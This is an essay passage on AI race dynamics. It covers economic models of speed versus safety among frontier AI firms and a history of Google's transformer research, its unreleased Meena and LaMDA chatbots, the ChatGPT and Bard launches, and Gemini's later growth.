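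*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed and less to safety, which raises the risk of catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they would expect a net loss from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

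According to the same account, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar question numerically and gets a less encouraging answer. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company. Gan assumes that three racing companies would take 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe, figures taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, and then calculates the results for other cases.

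| Who races, and under what rule | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three companies, common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single share of compute spent on research that would be best for the companies jointly. Without a limit on delay, that share is 0.06%, which is close to stopping. If only one of the three companies adopts it, the other two cut their shares from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This achieves 27% of the reduction that would come from all three adopting it. Smaller acts of restraint may not slow competitors at all. Competitors may even speed up, depending on how large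 the prize is compared with the rest of a company's value.

Gan also comes closest, among these papers, to giving a figure for how much a capability lead raises a company's chance of commercial success. A company that is a year ahead of two evenly matched competitors wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. The 55% is the value that makes racing companies choose to spend half their compute on research, as the scenario assumes they do, and Gan didn't estimate it from real markets.

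Gan's formula for the effect of a pause can be used to estimate roughly how much risk a usable lead could remove. The calibration assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the period, with safety research continuing, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project's guess about a different policy. For shorter pauses, the formula gives about 69% for two months, 57% for six and 48% for nine. So the two to nine months in Greenblatt's version of Plan C would remove between 6 and 27 percentage points of risk, assuming that no competitor reaches the dangerous stage in the meantime and that everything goes at full speed afterwards.

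The starting figure of 75% is contentious. When Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, so any kind of restraint can achieve much less.

Gan also finds that if every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could gain a lead by hurrying, so the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule on their own. This is an argument against seeking a lead and for the public research in AI 2040's Plan A. But Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who could also read the findings, and notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private.

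### A race between people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people in a race respond to their position in it, which equations can't show. Participants recruited through the online platform Prolific played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player who was further ahead won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

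Players who chose Unsafe risked losing all their earnings from the race, but only if they won or tied. The probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for someone who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for someone who had chosen it half the time. The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time.

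Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% played no more safely than people facing 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that people copied their opponents. The odds of an Unsafe choice were a little over half as high after a round in which both players had chosen Safe as after one in which only the opponent had chosen Unsafe.

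The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26% (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). The effect was no longer statistically significant without a control for each player's first choice (p = 0.113). The effect also reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The further ahead they were, the somewhat more likely they were to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as causal.

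If the pattern is real, it gives some support to the idea that a comfortable leader takes fewer risks. The effect of the opponent's last move is better established, and it suggests that a leader easily loses its caution when the company behind it is reckless. But playing a game for twenty minutes and a few pounds is very different from running an AI company, and a setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and extends it to more than two companies.

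### What the models leave out

None of these models has separate steps for having an idea, building the strongest system and getting people to use it. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a single number for capability. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish internal AI systems from deployed ones, but assume that every internal system is deployed after a fixed delay.

The models also mostly leave out leakage from the leader to its followers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms have the same top speed, so a follower can never overtake a leader that keeps racing. Real followers can learn from the leader and may make the same progress faster than it did. If so, a lead provides less safety than the models imply, and how much less depends on how quickly competitors catch up.

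These models leave out some things, which may make the plan to spend a lead on safety look worse than it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed whatever the leader does with its time, and Gan's racing companies spend a fixed 5% of their compute on safety. Armstrong and colleagues treat safety only as lost speed, although some precautions also make a product more reliable and easier to sell. A leader that could speed up safety research, or share its results with the company behind it, would get more safety from each month of its lead than these models predict.

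The models also leave out employees who might quit, investors, and a government that might order a competitor to stop. Gan's companies are identical, so none is more careful than the others. Gan says that observable leads, among other things, could change the results.

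## Google's transformer and BERT against OpenAI's GPT, 2017 to 2020

The best-known test of whether a research lead becomes a capability lead began in June 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Over the next three years, Google built strong transformers and put them into its products. In 2020 OpenAI used the same design to build GPT-3, which was ten times the size of any earlier model of its kind.

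### How a transformer processes a sentence

Before 2017, most of the best language systems used recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time, updating a running summary at each word. Each update can't start until the previous one has finished. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and adding chips doesn't solve the problem.

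In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the running summary and relied entirely on attention, which earlier systems had mostly used alongside such a summary. For each word in the sentence "The fisherman sat on the bank and cast his line," the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query for "bank" with the key for every word in the sentence and gives more weight to the words that match better. It then averages all the values using these weights, and the result helps form a new representation of "bank". In a well-trained network, "fisherman" and "line" might get large weights and shift the representation towards rivers and away from money.

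In symbols,

attention = softmax(QKᵀ ÷ √d) × V,

where Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values for all the words, and d is the number of entries in each query. The softmax function turns the comparison scores into positive weights that add up to one. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming so extreme that training stalls.

The calculation for "bank" doesn't have to wait for the calculation for "on", so the chips can work on every word at once. The network's layers run one after another, but a long sentence needs no more layers than a short one. But the network compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. This hardly matters for single sentences. Vaswani and colleagues calculated that an attention layer needs less computation than a recurrent one when the text has fewer words than there are numbers representing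 each word (512 in their standard model).

Google's researchers tested the transformer mainly on translation. The smaller of their two models trained for 12 hours on one machine with eight graphics chips and scored 27.3 on a standard measure of English-to-German translation. The best earlier system, which combined several models, had scored 26.4 after about 23 times as much computation. The larger transformer trained for three and a half days and scored 28.4.

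A small lab could afford to try the transformer, and a developer with many more chips could now put them to use. Anyone who read the paper could benefit from both advantages, and the company willing to train the largest model had the most to gain.

### Predicting the next word and filling in a missing one

The original transformer had an encoder, which processed the sentence to be translated, and a decoder, which wrote the translation one word at a time. Attention in the encoder covers the words on both sides of each word, but in the decoder it covers only the words so far, because the rest of the translation doesn't exist yet. OpenAI built GPT from the decoder, and Google built BERT from the encoder.

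OpenAI published GPT, a model trained to predict the next word, in June 2018. Given "The fisherman sat on the", it has to predict "bank", and given "The fisherman sat on the bank", it has to predict "and". A ten-word sentence provides nine predictions, and the training software can compute them all at once because it already has the whole text. GPT uses the same left-to-right prediction to write new text.

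Google published *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) four months later. The researchers hid 15% of the words at random and trained the model to fill them in, as in "The fisherman sat on the ___ and cast his line." GPT might reasonably predict "chair" there because it sees only the words before the blank, while BERT can also use "cast his line." Since real text has no blanks, they sometimes put in a random word or left the original instead. They also trained BERT to judge whether one passage really followed another.

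BERT therefore suits tasks where the whole text is available from the start, such as deciding whether a review is positive, matching a search query to a page, or marking the words in an article that answer a question. It is badly suited to writing, because the words that would follow the next one don't exist yet.

Developers adapted both models to particular tasks by fine-tuning, a short second round of training on labelled examples. For BERT this took at most an hour on one of Google's AI chips. Researchers usually compared the models on GLUE, a set of tests that include judging whether two questions mean the same thing or whether one sentence follows from another. BERT scored 80.5 and GPT 72.8.

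Devlin and colleagues also trained a smaller BERT, the same size as GPT. On a slightly different average of the GLUE tests, GPT scored 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the full BERT, about three times as large, 82.1. So of the seven-point gap between GPT and the full BERT, 4.5 points came from changes other than size, mainly the new training method, and 2.5 came from making the model larger. In 2018, this was some evidence for people at Google that better methods mattered more than bigger models.

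### Five models in two years

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters (weights) | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | OpenAI | About 110 million | 72.8 on GLUE, after fine-tuning |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 340 million | 80.5 on GLUE, after fine-tuning |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 55 on CoQA, without fine-tuning |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | Close to human level on many specific tasks, after fine-tuning |
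| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 85 on CoQA, without fine-tuning |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared misuse. On CoQA, a test of answering a series of questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored far below the best fine-tuned systems, which scored above 90. It scored just 4% on a test of factual questions.

Google was also making its models bigger. T5 had 32 times as many parameters as BERT and seven times as many as GPT-2, and it could write text rather than only fill in blanks. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues used both the encoder and decoder of the original transformer and turned every language task, even classification, into generating output text from input text. In late 2019 Google had a good claim to be ahead of OpenAI.

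GPT-3 was 16 times as large as T5 and about 1,600 times as large as the first GPT.

### The bet on scale

OpenAI had some reason to think that a much larger model would be worth building. In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a model's loss depends on its size, its training text and its compute. Loss is a number for how badly the model predicts the next word. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough text and training,

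loss = (c ÷ N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling removes roughly 5% of the loss. The exact shape of the network mattered much less.

A 5% improvement from doubling the model's size is small, but it was predictable. By this formula, going from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion would cut the loss by about 30%. Kaplan and colleagues also calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.4 times as large but use only about 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice directly to the development of models as large as GPT-3. Later research shifted the balance towards more text.

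Building GPT-3 was still a bet, because it would be more than a hundred times larger than any model behind the formula, and Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten out eventually. The formula also predicts loss, not whether a model can do something useful. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) thought it plausible that a model's ability to pick up a task from examples would grow with size in a similar way, and they built GPT-3 to test this.

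OpenAI gave GPT-3 each task as text, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, such as English sentences with their French translations. The model had to continue the pattern with no change to its weights, whereas fine-tuning usually takes thousands of labelled examples for every new task. GPT-3 scored 85 on the question-answering test CoQA this way, which cut the gap to the best fine-tuned systems from more than 35 points to a little over five. It scored 71% on a general-knowledge quiz, a record for systems that answer without looking anything up. It could also do three-digit arithmetic and write news articles that people had trouble telling from human ones. It did much worse on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

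Larger models did better across 42 benchmarks, and size helped more when the models were given examples. A user could therefore get a large model to do a new task just by describing it, which had mostly not worked with GPT-2.

OpenAI did not need a new research idea to build GPT-3. Brown and colleagues describe their method as a fairly straightforward scaling up of GPT-2's. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports a discussion in which researchers found it remarkable that GPT-3's new abilities came merely from a larger model and more text. One of them compared such projects to particle accelerators, which need many teams with different skills. Training a model of that size does take engineering that no formula provides, but the basic design came from Google, which had published it.

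### What Google did with its own invention

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has disputed the popular story that Google invented the transformer and left others to use it. In an interview that PPC Land dates to April 2026, he told the podcast Cheeky Pint that the research grew out of the need to improve translation and that Google "used it immediately in Search". He said BERT and a later model, MUM, produced some of the biggest jumps in search quality of that period. A 2023 column in Advisor Perspectives claims the opposite, that the transformer stayed "in relative hibernation for years" while Google struggled to turn research into services.

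The dates are closer to Pichai's version. Illia Polosukhin, one of the transformer's inventors, told NBC Chicago that Google Translate began using transformers in 2018, with a "massive improvement". Google's *Our 10 biggest AI moments so far* dates BERT's arrival in Search to 2019. PPC Land's timeline gives 2017, but BERT didn't exist then. MUM followed in 2021. Nayak (2021), a Google vice president, announced that it was 1,000 times more powerful than BERT and could generate text, but the announcement's opening doesn't define "powerful". Google took about a year to get the transformer into Translate and about two to get it into Search. "Immediately" is generous, but a year from BERT's publication to its use in a product as important as Search is quick.

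Google carried its research lead through to deployment. In 2019 and early 2020, far more people were probably using Google's transformers than OpenAI's, although few knew it. Google used them to improve products it already had. Pichai gives no figures for the gain in search quality, so outsiders can't judge how large it was.

Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, is more critical of the company than Pichai is. In a talk at Stanford in December 2025, he said that Google "underinvested" after the transformer paper and "didn't take it all that seriously". In the transcript in Stanford eCorner's *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he says Google didn't necessarily invest in scaling up the compute and was too scared to offer chatbots to the public because they say dumb things. He says OpenAI "ran with it" and had Google's own people, such as Ilya Sutskever. But Sutskever had helped found OpenAI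 in 2015, before the transformer existed, so he didn't bring the design from Google.

Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer and then worked on T5, left in 2021 and complained that Google was too cautious about releasing products based on large language models, according to Fast Company. By then Google had built the chatbots Meena and LaMDA but released neither. Shazeer was leaving to start a chatbot company, so this was partly a competitor's complaint. Most of the inventors had founded AI companies by March 2024, when they appeared together at an event NVIDIA described, and people who leave to found one have a reason to think their old employer was wasting its chances. Polosukhin had also left, so his praise for Google's early use of transformers is more convincing.

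These accounts are compatible. Google was quick to use transformers behind the scenes, but slow to build very large ones or to let the public talk to them. Search may help explain the difference, because a model that runs while someone waits for results has to be fast and cheap. Pichai says that Search teams now get time budgets in milliseconds. A model the size of GPT-3 would have been of little direct use to them.

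### Whether Google lost its lead or led on the wrong measure

GPT-3 did not beat the best fine-tuned systems at everything. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) names two exceptions: SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and SQuAD2, a reading test on which BERT had set a record. On the kind of test that BERT had won in 2018, OpenAI was still not clearly ahead in the summer of 2020. But GPT-3 was far ahead at doing a new task from a few examples, and Google had published nothing comparable.

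The older tests still mattered for Search, because a company that wants to rank web pages can collect thousands of labelled examples and fine-tune a model for that one job. But a general assistant has to handle requests that nobody has prepared it for, so those tests had become a poor guide to which company had the most capable model overall. Pichai thinks Google may also have missed a signal from computer code. OpenAI could see how well its models wrote code, where the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and later GPT-4 may have been more pronounced than in ordinary language. Google measured search quality very carefully, but that measure would not have shown how good a model was at programming.

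Google could probably have built a much larger T5 in 2020 and had a serious competitor to GPT-3. BERT was a dead end for anyone who wanted a chatbot, but T5 was not. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) attributes the field's later move to GPT-style models mostly to GPT's success, not to a limitation of T5's design. It cites a 2022 comparison in which models with both halves of the transformer did significantly better than GPT-style models for similar compute, once both had been trained to follow instructions. Even after GPT-3, *UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's own researchers, reported "no consensus" on the right design or training method.

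Google also had the means to do so. Brin points out that by 2025 it had been designing its own AI chips for about 12 years, and that it had enormous data centres well before most competitors. OpenAI was much smaller. So Google seems to have lost a capability lead that it could have kept, and its choice of measures helps explain why it didn't see this coming. The claim that it could have kept the lead rests partly on hindsight, since in 2019 nobody knew that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 would be worth the money. Brin also thinks that better algorithms have contributed more to AI progress over the past decade than scale has. If he's right, Google's preference for new methods was more reasonable than it looks.

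Little of this had to do with safety. Google held back products because it feared embarrassing chatbots, but that fear didn't stop it from training a very large model without releasing it. A careful company with Google's resources could have made the same bet as OpenAI.

Spending a lead on safety also requires the leader to know where it stands, which is the more awkward problem. OpenAI published GPT a year after the transformer paper, and Google overtook it four months later. When Google published T5 in October 2019, it would have looked ahead of OpenAI on both the usual tests and the public parameter counts. OpenAI overtook it with GPT-3 seven months later, even though Google hadn't paused. If Google had stopped for a year of safety work after publishing T5, OpenAI would have published GPT-3 with five months of the pause left.

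## Google's unreleased chatbots and the release of ChatGPT

A company can also lose its advantage after it has built a strong model, by failing to get people to use it. Google had a chatbot that could hold a convincing conversation almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google repeatedly decided not to release the chatbot to the public, although it could have done so easily because hundreds of millions of people already used its products.

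### Meena and its quality score

In January 2020, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues) presented Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

To measure how human Meena seemed, the researchers had crowd workers judge whether each of its replies made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. If someone says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks. The overall score is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. Without the test for specificity, a chatbot could score well by giving vague replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific,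 so it scored 35%.

Meena scored 79% in open-ended chats with crowd workers, compared with 86% for people and about 56% for the best of the other chatbots tested. Scores rose almost linearly across versions of Meena as they got better at predicting the next word, and the researchers suggested that better prediction might be enough to reach a human score. In the same month, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that larger models predict better, so Google's chatbot team had its own reason to want a much larger model.

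Google designed this score and ran the tests itself. The score also covered little of what would later worry the company's executives. The judges marked replies down if they looked factually wrong, but they used common sense without looking anything up. They didn't rate whether a reply was offensive or dangerous.

### Refused releases and two departures

Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, reports that the Meena team wanted to release the chatbot, even if only in limited form, as OpenAI had first done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. Google had announced those principles in 2018, around the time employees were protesting against its military work.

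Daniel De Freitas, who had started Meena as a side project, kept working on it with Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors. They gave it more data and computing power, and the team renamed it LaMDA. From 2020 the pair looked for ways to put it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't allow a public demonstration.

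In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, showed an audience two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto and a paper aeroplane. Google said in its announcement, *LaMDA*, that the most important question about such technology was whether it adhered to the company's AI principles. The announcement gave no release date.

When De Freitas and Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai personally asked them to stay and continue working on LaMDA, but didn't promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character, which released its software the following year. Shazeer later said that they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". By holding LaMDA back, Google lost two of the people who understood it best, which is one way a long pause causes leakage.

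In August 2022 Google let some outsiders try LaMDA through controlled demonstrations in an app called AI Test Kitchen, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Users had to follow structured scenarios and couldn't chat freely. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, said the company had also considered a release that May but dropped the idea when his conclusions caused controversy among the staff. Google later fired him and said his concerns had no merit.

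### ChatGPT, the "code red" and Bard

Early in November 2022, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice president of research, explained the company's caution to the Associated Press. He said Google didn't want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls", and that it wouldn't be responsible for Google to lead the way (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT*). Four weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT free to anyone with an internet connection.

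At a staff meeting the next month, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small startup and so had to move more conservatively, according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. But before the end of December, Google's leaders declared a "code red". In an internal memo that CNBC saw, the LaMDA team was told to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over its other projects.

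Google announced its response to ChatGPT, a chatbot called Bard, on 6 February 2023. Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in a demonstration video, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply, as Fortune (2023) reported. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 and 111 days after it released ChatGPT. By then, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Google had kept its own chatbots from the public for the 34 months between the Meena paper and ChatGPT's release.

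Google lowered its standards to move quickly. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. Google scored products in several categories before launch. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told her team that products might not need to reach 99% on fairness, and that 80% or 85% might be enough. Child safety still required 100%. Employees said leaders expected the public to forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment.

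Staff who tested Bard were alarmed: one called it "a pathological liar", and another said its advice on how to land a plane would regularly have led to a crash. In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today, Gennai removed that recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Gennai disputes this. She says that she added risks to the document, that the reviewers weren't supposed to rule on an experiment, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision.

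Google kept some precautions when it opened Bard. It limited how much each person could chat with the chatbot and put it on a separate site from Search (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was under similar pressure. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote to colleagues that worrying just then about things they could fix later would be an "absolutely fatal error". He believed that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term just because it started first, sometimes by only weeks. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready, and pushed every product team to adopt it. According to Communications Today, ChatGPT's success then made Microsoft and Google more willing to take risks with their ethical guidelines.

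### Why Google had waited

Nemade's main explanation for why Google didn't release its chatbots is public relations. In Kantrowitz's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, he says leaders always had public relations in mind and remembered Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users goaded Tay into expressing support for Hitler, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day. Nemade was there when Google refused to release Meena, but he had left the project before most of the decisions about LaMDA.

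Dean gave a fuller account in an early 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer — 25 years at Google*. People at Google judged chatbots as they would a search engine, which should ideally be right every time, and the models fell far short of that. They also said offensive things. Google knew that employees stuck at home in the pandemic had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch, but Dean admits that the company failed to appreciate how useful a chatbot could be for jobs nobody would give a search engine, such as summarising a text or drafting a note to a vet.

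On this account, Google waited partly because it expected to gain little. In the same interview, Shazeer says Google probably needed to see what other companies did to recognize the size of the opportunity. But he and De Freitas had told colleagues years earlier that chatbots would transform search. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who was then at Google, says in ITPro's *‘LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT’* that about half the people there thought LaMDA was the future of search. The other half thought it would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine the search business.

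Google had a commercial reason to wait, because chatbots threatened its search business. Google earns money when people click on advertisements beside search results, and advertisements are hard to fit into a conversation, as TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* pointed out days after ChatGPT's release. Answering a query with a chatbot also cost much more than running an ordinary search. Dexter Thillien, an analyst O'Brien interviewed, thought ChatGPT was too expensive and too inaccurate to threaten Google's search business.

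Cost seems the weakest of these explanations. Thillien was an outsider talking about ChatGPT, and Dean, Nemade and Suleyman don't mention cost. The cost of answering billions of queries might have kept LaMDA out of Search, but the team had also asked for outside researchers to get access. Google could easily have afforded that, and it wouldn't have taken any advertising revenue from Search. Fear of what people would get the chatbot to say explains the refusal better.

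Pichai says the product wasn't ready. In October 2025 he credited OpenAI with going first and said Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later anyway, according to NDTV. Nemade is convinced that Google would have held the technology back without pressure from OpenAI. Nobody can know which of them is right, but Google had already turned down several chances to release it.

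### Protecting the company and protecting the public

A company may hold a model back to protect its reputation or to protect other people. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice threatens both, so while Google was waiting, an outsider couldn't easily have told which mattered more to Google. TheWrap's column predicted that ChatGPT would take criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google, and that its mistakes would teach people to be sceptical of chatbots. That would make a release less risky for Google's reputation, but it would do much less to protect someone who followed Bard's advice on landing a plane.

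Google's behaviour after ChatGPT suggests that it had waited mainly because it feared for its reputation and saw little value in chatbots. Calling Bard an experiment did more to protect Google from blame than to protect users from bad advice. Alphabet's share price fell after Bard made a single error about a telescope, which shows that the fear was realistic.

But concern for safety also played a part. Google kept its strictest standard for child safety, and its reviewers objected that Bard could harm users. There was a reasonable argument for releasing it anyway: if people can already get bad advice from ChatGPT, a second chatbot with the same faults does less additional harm than the first. But every company except the first to release can make that argument, so a cautious company can end up adopting the standards of its least cautious competitor.

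The harms at issue were false, biased and offensive answers, which are much less serious than the dangers that a plan to spend a lead on safety is meant for. A company that believed its model could cause a catastrophe might delay release for longer. But it would also be under more pressure to release, since a model that powerful would be worth far more.

### What the wait bought

Google did use some of the time for safety work. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena and not far short of GPT-3. The researchers added scores for qualities that the Meena tests had mostly left out. These included safety, which covered harmful suggestions and unfair bias, and groundedness, the share of factual claims that authoritative sources could support.

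Making LaMDA larger improved the quality of its conversation but did much less for safety and groundedness, so the researchers trained it further on examples that people had labelled. For each reply, LaMDA produced several candidates, and a filter removed those that looked unsafe. The system could then look up factual claims with a search tool and revise the reply before choosing the best one. These changes significantly improved every score, but LaMDA remained below human level on safety and groundedness.

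This research was useful, and Google published it, so competitors could use it too. But it seems a modest result for nearly three years. In that time Google pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute that began with a paper on the risks of large language models, though Google says Gebru resigned. Bloomberg's sources described the remaining ethics staff as disempowered and demoralised by 2023. Despite the work on LaMDA, Google's own reviewers thought that Bard, which used LaMDA's technology, wasn't ready.

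Google had no plan that tied the delay in releasing its chatbots to its safety work. It never said publicly what score would be good enough for a release, or how long it would wait. A company that deliberately uses a lead for safety could do better by deciding in advance what it needs to find out and assigning people to do it. But a company can easily drop the standards it sets. Google had written principles, reviewers and launch scores, and its leaders overrode or relaxed them when a competitor got ahead.

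Google's wait may also have had an unplanned benefit. ChatGPT's success set off a race among the largest technology companies. If Google had released Meena in 2020 and it had become popular, that race might have begun almost three years earlier, with less safety research to draw on. But Meena was much weaker than ChatGPT, and the public might have ignored it.

### Whether Google still had a lead in 2022

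Unless Google had a better chatbot than ChatGPT, its case doesn't show a research lead failing to become a deployment lead. Suleyman calls LaMDA "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". Lemoine said it would "smoke" ChatGPT, and TheWrap described it as more capable. But Suleyman was running Microsoft's AI business when he said this, and he had left Google frustrated that it wouldn't release LaMDA. Lemoine believed that LaMDA was conscious. The novelist Robin Sloan, one of several authors Google invited to test a writing assistant built on LaMDA, found the assistant of little use and thought ChatGPT was no better for literary work.

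Google was probably ahead in conversational AI in 2020 and 2021. By late 2022, LaMDA and ChatGPT may have been good at different things. LaMDA's main quality score rewarded the sensible, specific and interesting replies of a pleasant companion, but people quickly started using ChatGPT for tasks such as writing code. As with BERT, Google may have been leading on a measure that did little to predict what people would want.

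If LaMDA was better, OpenAI took the deployment lead with a weaker model because people could use it. If ChatGPT was better, its success is good evidence that a capability lead can turn into a deployment lead, since OpenAI had no large consumer product to promote it through. In both cases, the model Google kept unreleased did not help Google hold the market. A company that spends months on safety before a release should expect to lose users to any competitor that launches a good enough product in the meantime.

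### Google's recovery with Gemini

In 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, the new group's chief executive, discussed the plan to stay competitive in a July interview, Podchaser's *Inside Google’s big AI shuffle* (2023). The new group shared out its chips differently. Shazeer says that at Google Brain each researcher had roughly one credit's worth of computing, which people could pool. The Gemini models, which succeeded LaMDA, were mostly a top-down project. This made it easier to concentrate people and chips on one very large model, and Shazeer says it led to more collaboration, with fewer groups building the same thing. But he thinks it gives researchers less reason to admit that an idea isn't working.

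Shazeer rejoined Google in 2024 and became one of Gemini's three co-leads, alongside Dean. By the time of their interview, Gemini 2 led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote on answers from competing models. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, the analyst Neil Shah told Fortune (2025) that the company was "a sleeping giant that is now fully awake". Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Sergey Brin, the co-founder who had criticised Google's slow start, was programming again on recent projects, including Gemini. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported that a Gemini 4 model called Carbon led one AI index by late October 2026.

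Use of Gemini has also grown quickly. The app had 950 million monthly users in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*, and had passed a billion by October. The figures below compare Google with the two leading specialist companies. The revenue figure for Google comes from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

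| Company | Use of its main AI app in autumn 2026 | Revenue, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.2 billion users a week | About $10 billion |
| Anthropic | Less than 10% of chatbot sessions | About $17 billion |
| Google | 1 billion users a month | $127.6 billion in total, including $30.7 billion from Cloud |

ChatGPT is further ahead of Gemini than these user numbers suggest. Gemini's weekly user count must be lower than a billion, because its monthly count includes people who don't use it every week. Graphite's estimate of chatbot sessions also puts ChatGPT far ahead. However, these counts leave out AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search, which had more than a billion monthly users in July. If AI Mode counts as a chatbot, Google may reach about as many people as OpenAI.

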